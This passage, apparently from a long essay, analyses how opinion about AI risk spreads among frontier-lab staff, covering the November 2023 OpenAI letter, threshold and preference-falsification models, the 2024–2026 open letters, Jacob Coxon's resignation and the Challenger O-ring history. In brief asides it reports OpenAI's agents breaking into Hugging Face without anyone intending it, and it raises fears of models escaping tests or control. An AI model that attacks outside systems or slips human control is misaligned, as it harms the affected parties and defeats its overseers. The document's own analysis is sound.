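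At Anthropic, new hires probably affect the mix of opinions more than departures do. In 2025 the company hired 22 people in research and advanced engineering roles for every one who left, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta, according to data from the firm Zeki reported in Fortune (2026). According to a calculation in Exame's *Entrar na Anthropic virou passaporte para o clube dos milionários* (2026), $100,000 of Anthropic stock granted in 2023 would have been worth about $23 million on paper by August 2026, before accounting for dilution and limits on selling. If Amodei was right to question newcomers' motives, Anthropic's staff could become much less worried about AI on average even if every worried employee stayed.

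### The figures that would settle it

To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need anonymous risk estimates from all of a lab's staff before the departures, linked to each person's job, length of service and next employer. If worried people left no faster than unworried colleagues with similar jobs and length of service, the exits were probably ordinary turnover. A second survey of those who stayed would show whether their estimates had fallen, and asking new hires the same questions would separate out the effect of hiring. Comparing the number of concerns staff raised before and after a well-known resignation would help show whether it had made them more or less willing to speak up.

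Nobody appears to have all of these figures. SignalFire and Zeki have data on where people work but not on what they believe about AI. The labs know who left each team and when, and presumably ask many of them why, but none has published this information alongside estimates of risk. OpenAI's exit interviews from before May 2024 would be of limited use anyway because of the threat to vested equity.

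## The November 2023 letter at OpenAI and how near-unanimity forms

In November 2023, nearly everyone at OpenAI signed an open letter threatening to leave unless the board of directors resigned and reinstated Sam Altman, whom it had just dismissed as chief executive. The number of signatures doesn't prove that nearly everyone there supported him. People often sign a letter partly because others have, so there can be many more signatures than people who would have acted alone.

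### One person's threshold

A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person will join them. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, placed it at the point where the benefits of joining begin to exceed the costs. He imagined 100 people milling around a square. One has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, the second joins, those two are enough for the third, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

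Granovetter then replaced the person whose threshold was 1 with someone whose threshold was 2. The first person still breaks the window, but nobody is willing to go second, so the riot ends with one rioter. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51. He wrote that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as "solid citizens" who watched a troublemaker.

The general rule is

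r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

Here r(t) is the share of the group that has joined by time t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower. If 60 percent of the group has joined, everyone with a threshold of 60 percent or less will have joined by the next round. The process stops when those who have joined are too few to bring in anyone else.

Evenly spaced thresholds are an unusually fragile case, but Granovetter found a similar effect when the thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25. When the thresholds were close together, about six people out of 100 ended up rioting. As he spread them out without changing the average, the number suddenly jumped to nearly 100.

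Friendships can also lead people to join. Suppose someone will join a riot once half the crowd has joined. If 48 of 100 people are rioting and he gives everyone equal weight, he stays out. But if he has 20 friends in the crowd, 15 of them are rioting, and he gives each friend twice the weight of a stranger, it seems to him that 63 of 120 people have joined, or 52.5 percent, so he joins.

Granovetter suggested applying the model to strikes, because it is risky to be one of only a few strikers. Signing a staff letter early carries a similar risk. Two employees with the same threshold may have different opinions. One who adores the chief executive but hates confrontation might sign after 200 others have, and so might one who dislikes him but wants to protect the value of her shares.

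### Preference falsification

The economist Timur Kuran studied people who join a crowd they privately disagree with. He called this preference falsification, and in a later book he defined it as voicing a preference that one doesn't privately hold (quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*).

*Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) proposes a model in which people weigh their reputation against their integrity. Supporting a side helps a person's reputation more when that side has more visible support. Hiding a strong conviction compromises a person's integrity more than hiding a mild one. People ignore their own effect on the outcome because one person seldom changes it.

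An example helps to explain where a person's threshold for signing comes from. Suppose an OpenAI employee privately thinks the board was right. She would lose 6 units of self-respect if she signed. If she refused, she would lose 10 units of reputation multiplied by the share of colleagues who have signed. When half have signed, she would lose 5 units by refusing, so she refuses. When two-thirds have signed, she would lose 6.7, so she signs. Her threshold is 60 percent, though her opinion of the board never changed. A colleague who would lose 11 units of self-respect by signing would never sign, because refusing could lose him at most 10 units of reputation.

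Kuran wanted to explain why revolutions surprise even well-informed people. In September 1977 the CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position very secure, and 16 months later he went into exile. Iranians who disliked him kept quiet while the opposition looked weak, and some of his supporters changed sides once it looked strong. A count in either period would have been a poor measure of what people believed.

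### Five days in November

On Friday, November 17, OpenAI's board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no examples, although it had many. In an October 2025 deposition, partly reproduced on LessWrong as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Ilya Sutskever described a 52-page memo he had written for the independent directors. In it he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of turning executives against one another. Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, whom the board made interim chief executive. Sutskever sent the memo using a form of disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak.

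Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but he misjudged the staff. Keach Hagey, a biographer of Altman, reported in The Wall Street Journal that Sutskever had expected employees to cheer, but he said in his deposition that he had not expected them to feel strongly either way.

OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that letting this happen would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher on the board, replied that it would be consistent with the mission. Tasha McCauley, another director, later testified that board members had heard reports of Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, phoning employees to say, "There's been an evil coup" (testimony reported by Piedmont Exedra). Her account is secondhand, but if the calls took place, some staff heard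 Altman's side directly from him, while the board gave them one vague announcement.

Late on Sunday, the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming company Twitch, and Microsoft hired Altman (The Christian Science Monitor, *Microsoft hired the ex CEO of OpenAI*, 2023). Business Insider later reported, citing an employee, that a group of longtime staff had drafted the letter and started phoning colleagues that night to urge them to sign. These staff had the most influence and the most money at stake.

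The signers objected to how the board had dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as a director, according to *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* (2023). They complained that the directors had never given written evidence for their allegations, and they quoted the remark about destroying the company. They wrote that they might leave and join Altman at Microsoft unless the whole board resigned.

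Tech Monitor (2023) reported 505 signatures from a staff of 700, although Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) put the workforce at about 770. McKay's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement* updated the count through Monday but didn't specify a time zone. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) gave the end-of-day total.

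| Monday, November 20 | Signatures | Share of about 770 staff | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First public count | 505 | 66% | Tech Monitor |
| 11:45 a.m. | More than 650 | 84% | McKay |
| 2:11 p.m. | More than 700 | 91% | McKay |
| 6:58 p.m. | More than 737 | 96% | McKay |
| End of the day | 747 | 97% | The Irish Times |

These figures can't show whether people followed one another. Signing could have slowed gradually because staff were following one another and few were left to sign, or because they would all have signed anyway and woke up at different times. About two-thirds had signed before the first public count, so the table omits the most informative period. A researcher would need to know the order in which people signed and how many names each person could see before signing.

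Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their board seats, and the former Twitter chairman Bret Taylor and the economist Lawrence Summers joined. Fortune (2023) noted that people considered the new directors friendlier to investors.

Few signers can have known about Sutskever's memo. The first 505 names included Sutskever himself, who was a director and so was demanding his own resignation, and Murati, who had supplied his screenshots. An engineer who wondered whether the board had a good case could reasonably have taken these two signatures as evidence that it didn't. Yet Murati testified in 2026 that Altman had been "creating chaos" and had at times deceived her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Sutskever also confirmed in court what he had written.

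The public learned more only in May 2024, when Toner accused Altman of withholding information from the board for years. She said the directors had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had launched (Fortune, 2024).

### Why people signed

Some employees did want Altman back. The Guardian quoted one researcher who posted that everyone at OpenAI was united and that without Altman and Brockman there would be no company left to govern. Many employees, including Murati, also posted "OpenAI is nothing without its people", though this slogan praises the staff and doesn't mention Altman. According to another Fortune (2024) article, Altman had at first held on to both the researchers devoted to the nonprofit mission and the people who wanted to sell products quickly. His supporters therefore didn't have to agree on what OpenAI was for.

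Of the possible motives for signing the letter, fear that the company would collapse has the best direct evidence. Sutskever testified in 2026 that he signed to try to keep OpenAI from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). In his deposition, he said he hadn't been worried about losing his equity. That stake is now worth about $7 billion (WIRED, *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*), so he has a reason to speak well of the company. But he also repeated damaging claims about its chief executive, which makes his account of his own motives more believable.

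Rosie Campbell, the policy researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, told the jury that she signed because she feared employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would be even less committed to AI safety. Toner said employees believed they had only two options, Altman's return or the end of the company. An employee who believed this might sign even if she agreed with all of the board's complaints.

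Many employees also stood to make money. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that would value OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the company's collapse would presumably have ended the deal. The sale gave employees a reason to sign whatever they thought of Altman, and would have lowered many people's thresholds for signing at the same time. The evidence that it had this effect is mostly the timing of the sale, since people rarely volunteer that they signed something for money. An employee who said she wanted to save the company might have been thinking of both her colleagues and the money she stood to make.

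The threat to resign carried unusually little financial risk. Strikers normally risk their income, but the signers wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone, and Salesforce's chief executive publicly offered to match the pay of any OpenAI employee who joined his company. Still, Campbell signed partly to avoid Microsoft, and Business Insider reported that many of her colleagues didn't want to work there either. The board gave in before any of the signers had to show whether they would resign.

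The late-night phone calls suggest pressure from colleagues. An OpenAI employee who posts on X as "roon" disagreed, arguing that half the company had signed between two and three in the morning and that peer pressure couldn't achieve that. But a friend who calls at that hour can be hard to refuse, and someone awake during a crisis is probably watching what everyone else does. Refusing to sign also became more conspicuous during the day. When 505 employees had signed, about 265 had not. By the evening only 23 had not, and any manager could have guessed that each of them either disagreed or was on vacation.

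Toner emphasized fear of reprisal in her TED AI Show interview, *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024). Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* quotes her as saying that employees "were really afraid of what might happen to them" because they had seen Altman retaliate. She has an obvious reason to prefer this explanation, since the signers had called her and the other directors incompetent.

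Sutskever's memo appears to support her, because one section describes alleged retaliation against Murati. But his evidence came from Murati, and he testified that he hadn't spoken to the human resources executive who attended the meetings. Toner had seen the memo, and the board had heard from Murati and other executives, so the three accounts are not independent. Altman told the jury he disagreed with testimony that he was dishonest. The trial's outcome doesn't settle the question either. Tolomia (2026), in *Sam Altman beat Elon Musk in the AI world's biggest courtroom battle*, reported that Musk lost mainly because he had sued too late.

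These explanations probably apply to different people. Loyalty and money are the most plausible motives for those who drafted the letter, because they acted before anyone else had signed. Fear of standing out makes more sense for the last hundred signers than for the first. Fear for the company could have led people to sign at any stage. But nobody knows how many people signed for each reason, and only a secret ballot could have shown how many wanted Altman back.

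### The letter and views on AI risk

In later testimony, the directors put more weight on trust than on the fight between caution and speed that many people saw at the time. Toner said there was "no one single cause" and described a pattern of behavior involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Soon after his appointment, Shear wrote on X that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

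Safety was at issue, since the board couldn't oversee a risk it didn't know about. According to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*, Murati testified that Altman had claimed GPT-4 Turbo didn't need a review by the company's deployment safety board. Sutskever included this dispute in his memo, but admitted in his deposition that he had known about it only secondhand and didn't know whether the model had gone through the review.

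The 747 signatures on the letter show very little about how dangerous OpenAI's staff thought AI was, and the 23 missing ones show even less. An employee could consistently sign whether they put the chance of catastrophe at 30 percent or at zero. Sutskever was co-leading the Superalignment team when he signed, and Campbell signed partly because she cared about safety.

The outcome still weakened the people who had argued for caution. Campbell testified that it concerned her that the new directors didn't have "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. Sutskever lost his influence, which left the Superalignment team without its strongest advocate.

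Toner's remark about the mission may also have done some harm. OpenAI's charter puts its duty to humanity first, so a director could reasonably conclude that letting the company fail would sometimes be justified. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which that would be right, though he was sure these weren't the ones. But the signers had cited the remark as proof that the board was unfit, so anyone who later argued that OpenAI should stop its work for safety's sake risked sounding like the director whom 747 colleagues had wanted removed.

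The episode also taught employees that they could overturn a board's decision within days if they acted together. The 2023 signers had the executives' support, a guaranteed job offer and a financial interest in winning. Staff who later signed letters about AI risk had less support. An employee who asks her company to slow down usually has none of these advantages, so her signature is better evidence of what she believes.

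## How private worry became public dissent, 2024 to 2026

When OpenAI's staff campaigned for Altman's return in 2023, they could watch the number of signatures rise all day. An employee who feared an AI catastrophe had to guess how many colleagues agreed with her, mostly from what they were willing to say aloud.

### Pluralistic ignorance

Psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance for cases where most members of a group privately doubt a view but each thinks the others accept it. Suppose seven of the ten people on a team think their company is moving too fast, but only two say so. Each of the five silent critics takes her other colleagues' silence for agreement with the company, even though she knows her own silence doesn't mean that. She assumes that only two colleagues share her concern, when six do. In a 1993 study, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that Princeton students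 thought their fellow students were more comfortable with drinking on campus than they themselves were.

A public act can end this. If all seven critics sign a letter, each learns how many allies she has and knows that the others have learned it too. This shared awareness, called common knowledge, makes objecting safer because each critic can expect the others to back her up. An anonymous poll would not have this effect if only the manager saw the results.

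Employees can also stay silent when they know what their colleagues think. If the seven know they are a majority but fear their boss, they learn nothing from a letter, though it may protect them because he can hardly punish them all. To tell the two situations apart, a researcher would have to ask staff both what they think and what they believe their colleagues think. Nobody appears to have published such a survey from a frontier lab.

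People who organize statements about AI have long suspected that experts stay quiet partly because they don't know how many others share their concerns. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, which many lab leaders signed, with a note that experts could find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. The center wanted to create common knowledge of how many people took those risks seriously.

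### Thirteen signers in 2024

In June 2024, soon after OpenAI withdrew its threat to departing employees' equity, 13 current and former lab employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They listed risks ranging from deeper inequality to human extinction, and complained that confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising these concerns with anyone except the companies that might be mishandling the risks. They wrote that whistleblower laws offered little help because those laws focus on illegal activity and governments did not yet regulate many of these risks.

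The signers asked companies to give up agreements that banned criticism, to tolerate open criticism, and to create an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organization. They also wanted protection for employees who went public with confidential information after other routes had failed.

| Employer | Named signers | Anonymous signers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, current | 0 | 4 |
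| OpenAI, former | 5 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind, current | 1 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind, former | 1 | 0 |

All four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. They made up about 0.4 percent of the company's staff of just over 1,000. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either lab who signed by name.

A worried OpenAI engineer could learn from this list that she had at least four allies, but not who they were. She would have learned little about what had alarmed them, either. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Daniel Kokotajlo had made only one specific complaint to The New York Times, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 without proper testing. Microsoft denied this. Platformer expected people's existing views of the AI safety movement to shape how they read the letter.

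### Letters over the Pentagon

Employees of rival labs next organized over military use of AI. In early 2026, the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to allow its models to be used for domestic mass surveillance and for weapons that kill without human oversight. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk. The Decoder reported that more than 100 Google AI employees wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, to demand the same limits. Staff at Google and OpenAI also published a joint letter, "We Will Not Be Divided," urging their leaders to refuse the Pentagon's terms.

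An open letter from Google and OpenAI employees, supporting Anthropic and seeking limits on military AI, had more than 200 signatures on February 27, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). A day later it had 573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI, according to WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter*, and by March 10 Fortune (2026) put the total at nearly 900. About half of the early signers gave their names, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. Employees of rival labs, acting in a personal capacity, also backed Anthropic in a court filing.

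The organizers described something like pluralistic ignorance between companies. They wrote that the government was trying to make each company fear that the other would give in, and that this could only work "if none of us know where the others stand" (TechRadar, *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*).

The signatures are weak evidence of concern about catastrophic risk, since an employee can oppose mass surveillance and still think that talk of extinction is absurd. Signing was probably fairly safe at Google, because Dean had already voiced support for Anthropic's position. Both companies still made deals with the Pentagon, but hundreds of people now had some practice organizing with employees of a competitor.

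### Pacing the Frontier

On July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies published the petition "Pacing the Frontier." A copy of the public list saved that day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 533 signers from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, with the rest from smaller companies. Only 267 (24 percent) were anonymous. Nanda signed again, as did Daniel Ziegler, who had signed in 2024 as a former OpenAI employee and now worked at Anthropic.

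The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." These tools would make it possible to slow AI research once AI systems do most of it. The signers weren't asking any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that he had talked to many signers and they didn't want a pause (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

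The text also did not mention extinction. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute accused its drafters of playing down the danger, complaining that "emerging risks" could mean either models that break out of a test or machines that replace humanity. Zvi Mowshowitz thought the drafters were right to be vague because it let more people sign.

The 70 comments that signers left show that people with very different views accepted the same wording. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager at Anthropic, called it "insane and suicidal" to build machines smarter than people without knowing how to control them. Her colleague Jeremy Hadfield didn't believe the current pace was dangerous yet, and Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thought good outcomes were most likely. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, thought it prudent to be able to slow down. A signature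 is therefore good evidence that an employee takes rapid automation of AI research seriously, but not of how likely she thinks a catastrophe is.

Some signers wanted to inform one another as much as the government. Jeff Klingner, a software engineer at Google, wrote that coordination would become possible once staff at labs in China and the United States could see that the others also wanted to slow down. John Schulman, now at Thinking Machines, also said he had signed to help establish common knowledge.

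### How many of the staff signed

Jasmine Wang, then at OpenAI, later wrote that she and 1,385 others had signed the open letter. In a post that Mowshowitz quoted, she guessed that this was about 8 to 10 percent of all frontier lab employees, which would mean the labs employed between 14,000 and 17,000 people. Andrew Trask, an AI researcher, had estimated a lower share on the day the letter launched by looking up the companies' staff on LinkedIn. His figures appear in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

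| Company | Share who signed | Employees on LinkedIn | Signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |
| All three | 4.2% | 26,259 | 1,095 |

Dividing all 1,386 signers by Trask's total gives 5.3 percent. LinkedIn probably overcounts OpenAI, which planned to have only about 8,000 employees by the end of the year. If OpenAI had 6,000 employees, the share would be 6.4 percent, but including Meta and the smaller companies whose employees signed would lower it. Wang's guess therefore looks somewhat high, unless only a few thousand people at Google and Meta count as frontier lab staff.

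About nine in ten Anthropic employees hadn't signed by the evening of the launch, though their chief executive had. Many may never have been asked; Mowshowitz thought the organizers had concentrated on senior people.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon had signed the petition under his own name, but few people outside the industry had heard of him. He was 27, had studied mathematics at Cambridge and had joined OpenAI in 2023 through a program for researchers new to AI. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a former colleague considered him a "normal researcher", not especially vocal about safety. A friend had tried to talk him out of working on pretraining because it could be dangerous for the world, but he stayed. He told an interviewer that he had assumed governments would slow development down if they needed to.

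On September 8, 2026, after four months at Anthropic, he announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." He claimed that people at both companies earnestly believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He expected AI systems would soon be able to hack anything and acquire real power, and he denied that this was a marketing stunt. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

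Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure on the people doing it, though he did not call it fake, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). He said researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they believed a competitor would get there first if they stopped. He also argued that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

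Coxon told Axios that he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its rivals. The Free Press Journal, which relayed the interview, added that he worried about what teams might skip because of competition. He also thought the industry was sometimes too paranoid about OpenAI and China and used that fear as a reason to press on. His resignation is therefore evidence about what his colleagues believed, not about any particular misconduct. He rejects the label "whistleblower" because he thinks he only repeated in public what researchers say in private.

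Some of his colleagues agreed. The New York Times, in an article that The Irish Times reprinted, quoted messages from a group chat of Anthropic workers. "It's what we've all been saying," one wrote. Another wrote, "Jacob took the group chat public," and called it a good thing.

These two employees already knew what the others in the chat thought, so theirs was not a case of pluralistic ignorance, but colleagues outside the chat may not have known. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies for AI regulation, told the newspaper that people had kept quiet earlier because they were very scared of seeming too alarmist or too extreme. That fear would have kept them quiet in public even if they knew their colleagues agreed.

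Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, endorsed Coxon's claim within a day, on September 8 or 9 (sources differ). "Jacob is correct here; we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, though he didn't say how many colleagues he was speaking for. His own estimate of the chance was more than 10 percent within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

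Employees at rival labs followed that week. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that AI companies needed to slow down. On September 11, Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was "worried that AI will kill us all." Hubinger, Steele and Kirsch had already dissented publicly in July, when they signed "Pacing the Frontier" by name. Its wording about risks beyond human control was cautious, but in September Hubinger and Kirsch wrote about people dying.

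Staff also used office chat channels, encrypted chats and private dinners to discuss what to do next, according to a dozen employees who spoke to The New York Times. Six of the newspaper's sources said workers were urging executives to pause development until there were proper safeguards. On September 10, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff to help workers jointly hold companies to their safety commitments. She suggested that people wondering whether to quit also consider how to use their leverage if they stayed.

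### Who moved whom

Leaders responded within days. Altman told employees that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside rival labs, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become normal until there were widely recognized safety standards. On September 12, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier," in which he wrote that AI companies "must slow the pace" at which their models become more capable. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators inside the labs, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first on its own. Altman promised to match that commitment, Musk posted "Dario is right," and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the effort.

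It looks as though staff had moved their leaders, but the order of events over the whole summer is less clear.

| 2026 | Event | Who acted |
|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic, then Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, call for a way to slow development | Leaders |
| July 11–13 | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody intended it |
| July 28 | "Pacing the Frontier" | Staff and leaders |
| July 29 | Altman tells reporters about the "need to pace" AI | A leader |
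| September 8–11 | Coxon resigns, and Hubinger, Steele and Kirsch speak out | Staff |
| September 12 | Amodei's essay; Altman and Musk agree | Leaders |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's leaders had called for the means to slow down before the petition and the Hugging Face attack. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reported that Altman and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, wanted an international organization that could coordinate a slowdown. Staff who signed the petition about seven weeks later were asking for something their employers had already endorsed in principle. Amodei and Pachocki also signed, both companies announced their support, and Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording, so junior engineers at either company had very clear permission to sign.

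But permission doesn't explain why so many people wanted to sign. Nine people told The New York Times that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had met after the Hugging Face disclosure to discuss what to do, and many thought AI was being built too quickly. Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, mentioned the attack in his comment on the petition. Leaders were reacting to the same event, so it probably explains part of the change among both staff and leaders.

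Staff have the best claim to have influenced events in September. The July petition had asked for the option of slowing down, and Amodei was now arguing that the labs should do it. He published his essay four days after Coxon's post and said that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. But he may have started the essay before the post, and Anthropic had already said that it was acting to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflicted. Most likely, the July attack alarmed both staff and leaders, earlier statements from the top made it safe for staff to say so, and Coxon affected the timing of the leaders' response more than its content. The date of Amodei's first draft would help check this.

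Leaders outside these labs were less receptive. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. President Trump said that a "strong and smart" president was the only guardrail the country needed, and China dismissed the American executives' concerns as fearmongering.

### What researchers could bargain with

*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that by October, some researchers had nearly as much influence on the debate as Altman or Amodei. The best of them were so scarce that companies had offered pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars to compete for talent the previous year. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives had to prioritize safety and embrace regulation to keep such people.

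In Curi's clearest example, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, canceled a further $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had publicly criticized. Staff also said they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation toward working with lawmakers. It had recently backed an Illinois transparency bill and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits. A source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" the company.

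These people had reason to exaggerate the researchers' power, either to take credit or to explain why OpenAI had become a less reliable ally. An OpenAI spokesperson said the rapid advance of its technology ultimately drove the company's positions. Other sources told Curi that executives had also adapted to a political backlash, and now expected some regulation and wanted to influence it. Brockman's decision is harder to explain this way, because he could have supported moderate rules and still made the donation.

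The power is also limited to a small group. The signers of "Pacing the Frontier" included recruiters and a sales executive, whom a lab could replace much more easily than its best researchers. Companies can also make it harder for staff to find one another. After employees protested in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon AI program, Google shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, according to a person quoted in May by Fortune (2026).

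The day before Curi's article appeared, OpenAI announced the dismissals of Wang, Korbak and Balesni, which showed that even prominent researchers could lose their jobs. The dismissals may have frightened the unnamed employees who spoke to Mills for her November report, but those employees were discussing confidential models and would have had good reason to stay anonymous anyway.

### A campaign, or a new conformity

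Coxon said he decided to resign on his own, then sought advice from friends and people in AI safety, who quickly spread his statements. Some of them work at nonprofits whose funders have ties to effective altruism. Some AI enthusiasts see his resignation as part of a coordinated plot to bring in global regulations that favor the biggest companies. There was some coordination over publicity, but it doesn't show that he was insincere or that Anthropic was behind him. He also gave up equity that would have vested two months later.

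The suspicion is more reasonable when it concerns executives, who could benefit from rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. But the danger could be real whatever their motives. The digital rights group Fight for the Future took this position in *don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), a statement published two days after Amodei's essay.

Alternatively, lab staff may have come to expect alarm from one another. Some workers joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed. The investor Roy Bahat said sober researchers who used to pride themselves on being even-handed were "now sounding terrified." He took this as a sign of how serious things had become, but people would also sound more alike if they were copying one another.

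The signatures are evidence against strong pressure to conform, at least in July. In 2023, 97 percent of OpenAI's staff signed the letter for Altman's return, whereas even at Anthropic only about a tenth had signed "Pacing the Frontier" on its first day. The 267 people who signed anonymously can't have been trying to impress their colleagues, because their colleagues would never see their names. Pressure may have grown by September, when people around the world were discussing the subject, but nobody has comparable figures for that month.

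Conformity could also affect people who never signed anything. One anonymous Anthropic employee wrote in a comment on the petition that staff inside the companies were debating whether AI would advance itself "past our control in two years or four." An engineer who thinks this won't happen has no place in that debate. If he hears only alarmed colleagues, he may conclude that everyone else is worried and keep quiet. Other unworried engineers may then wrongly assume that he is worried too.

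## How warning signs are interpreted inside a lab

A lab's staff could misjudge a danger together even if every engineer said what she thought. They see faults in new models all the time, and most of these faults do no harm. After seeing enough harmless faults, people can come to treat as routine a fault that would have alarmed them a year earlier. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance in her study of the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

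### Challenger's seals

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Two rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan traced how engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had dealt with the rings since the earliest shuttle flights.

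The space shuttle's design allowed for no damage to the rubber rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, hot gas burned away part of one. The engineers investigated, found that a ring would still seal after losing more rubber than that, and noted that each joint had a second ring as a backup. They judged the risk acceptable and came to treat some erosion as normal. In January 1985, after the coldest launch so far, they found that gas had blown past a first ring. On a flight that April, a first ring failed altogether and the gas began to erode the second. NASA then placed a formal restriction on further launches but waived it every time, including for Challenger's last flight.

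Vaughan found the same sequence repeatedly. The engineers noticed a sign of danger, formally recognized that the risk had risen, reviewed the evidence, formally accepted the risk and launched. A safe landing then counted as a reason to accept the risk at the next review.

But a run of safe landings, like a perfect score on a set of safety tests, is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Challenger's last flight was the shuttle program's 25th. If every launch had carried a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been 0.96²⁴, or about 38 percent. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the official investigation, found that working engineers tended to put the risk near 1 in 100 and managers near 1 in 100,000. The 24 safe flights were little help in deciding between these estimates, since even the engineers' figure gave a 79 percent chance of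 such a run.

Pressure from colleagues played a part at the end. The night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying in the cold, and NASA's managers challenged them. A senior Thiokol executive told a colleague to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company reversed its advice. But this pressure can't explain why engineers had themselves agreed, over the preceding four years, that damage to the O-rings was acceptable.

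A person who conforms adjusts to her colleagues, but she can normalize a fault while working alone, by comparing it with the last one. An ally can help her resist group pressure but may not help her stop normalizing faults, because one who has seen the same long series of harmless faults may be just as used to them.

Diane Vaughan described NASA's "normalization of deviance" after the Challenger accident, when she already knew the outcome. Engineers accept many odd results that never hurt anyone, and the term is much easier to apply after an accident than before one.

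### The case for iterative deployment

Under its policy of iterative deployment, OpenAI expects some things to go wrong after a release. The company has defended this policy openly, arguing that nobody can foresee in a laboratory everything that millions of people will do with a model, and that a type of fault does less harm if it is discovered in a weak model than in a strong one. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman added that gradual releases give the public and governments time to adapt, and that OpenAI was becoming more cautious as its systems approached AGI.

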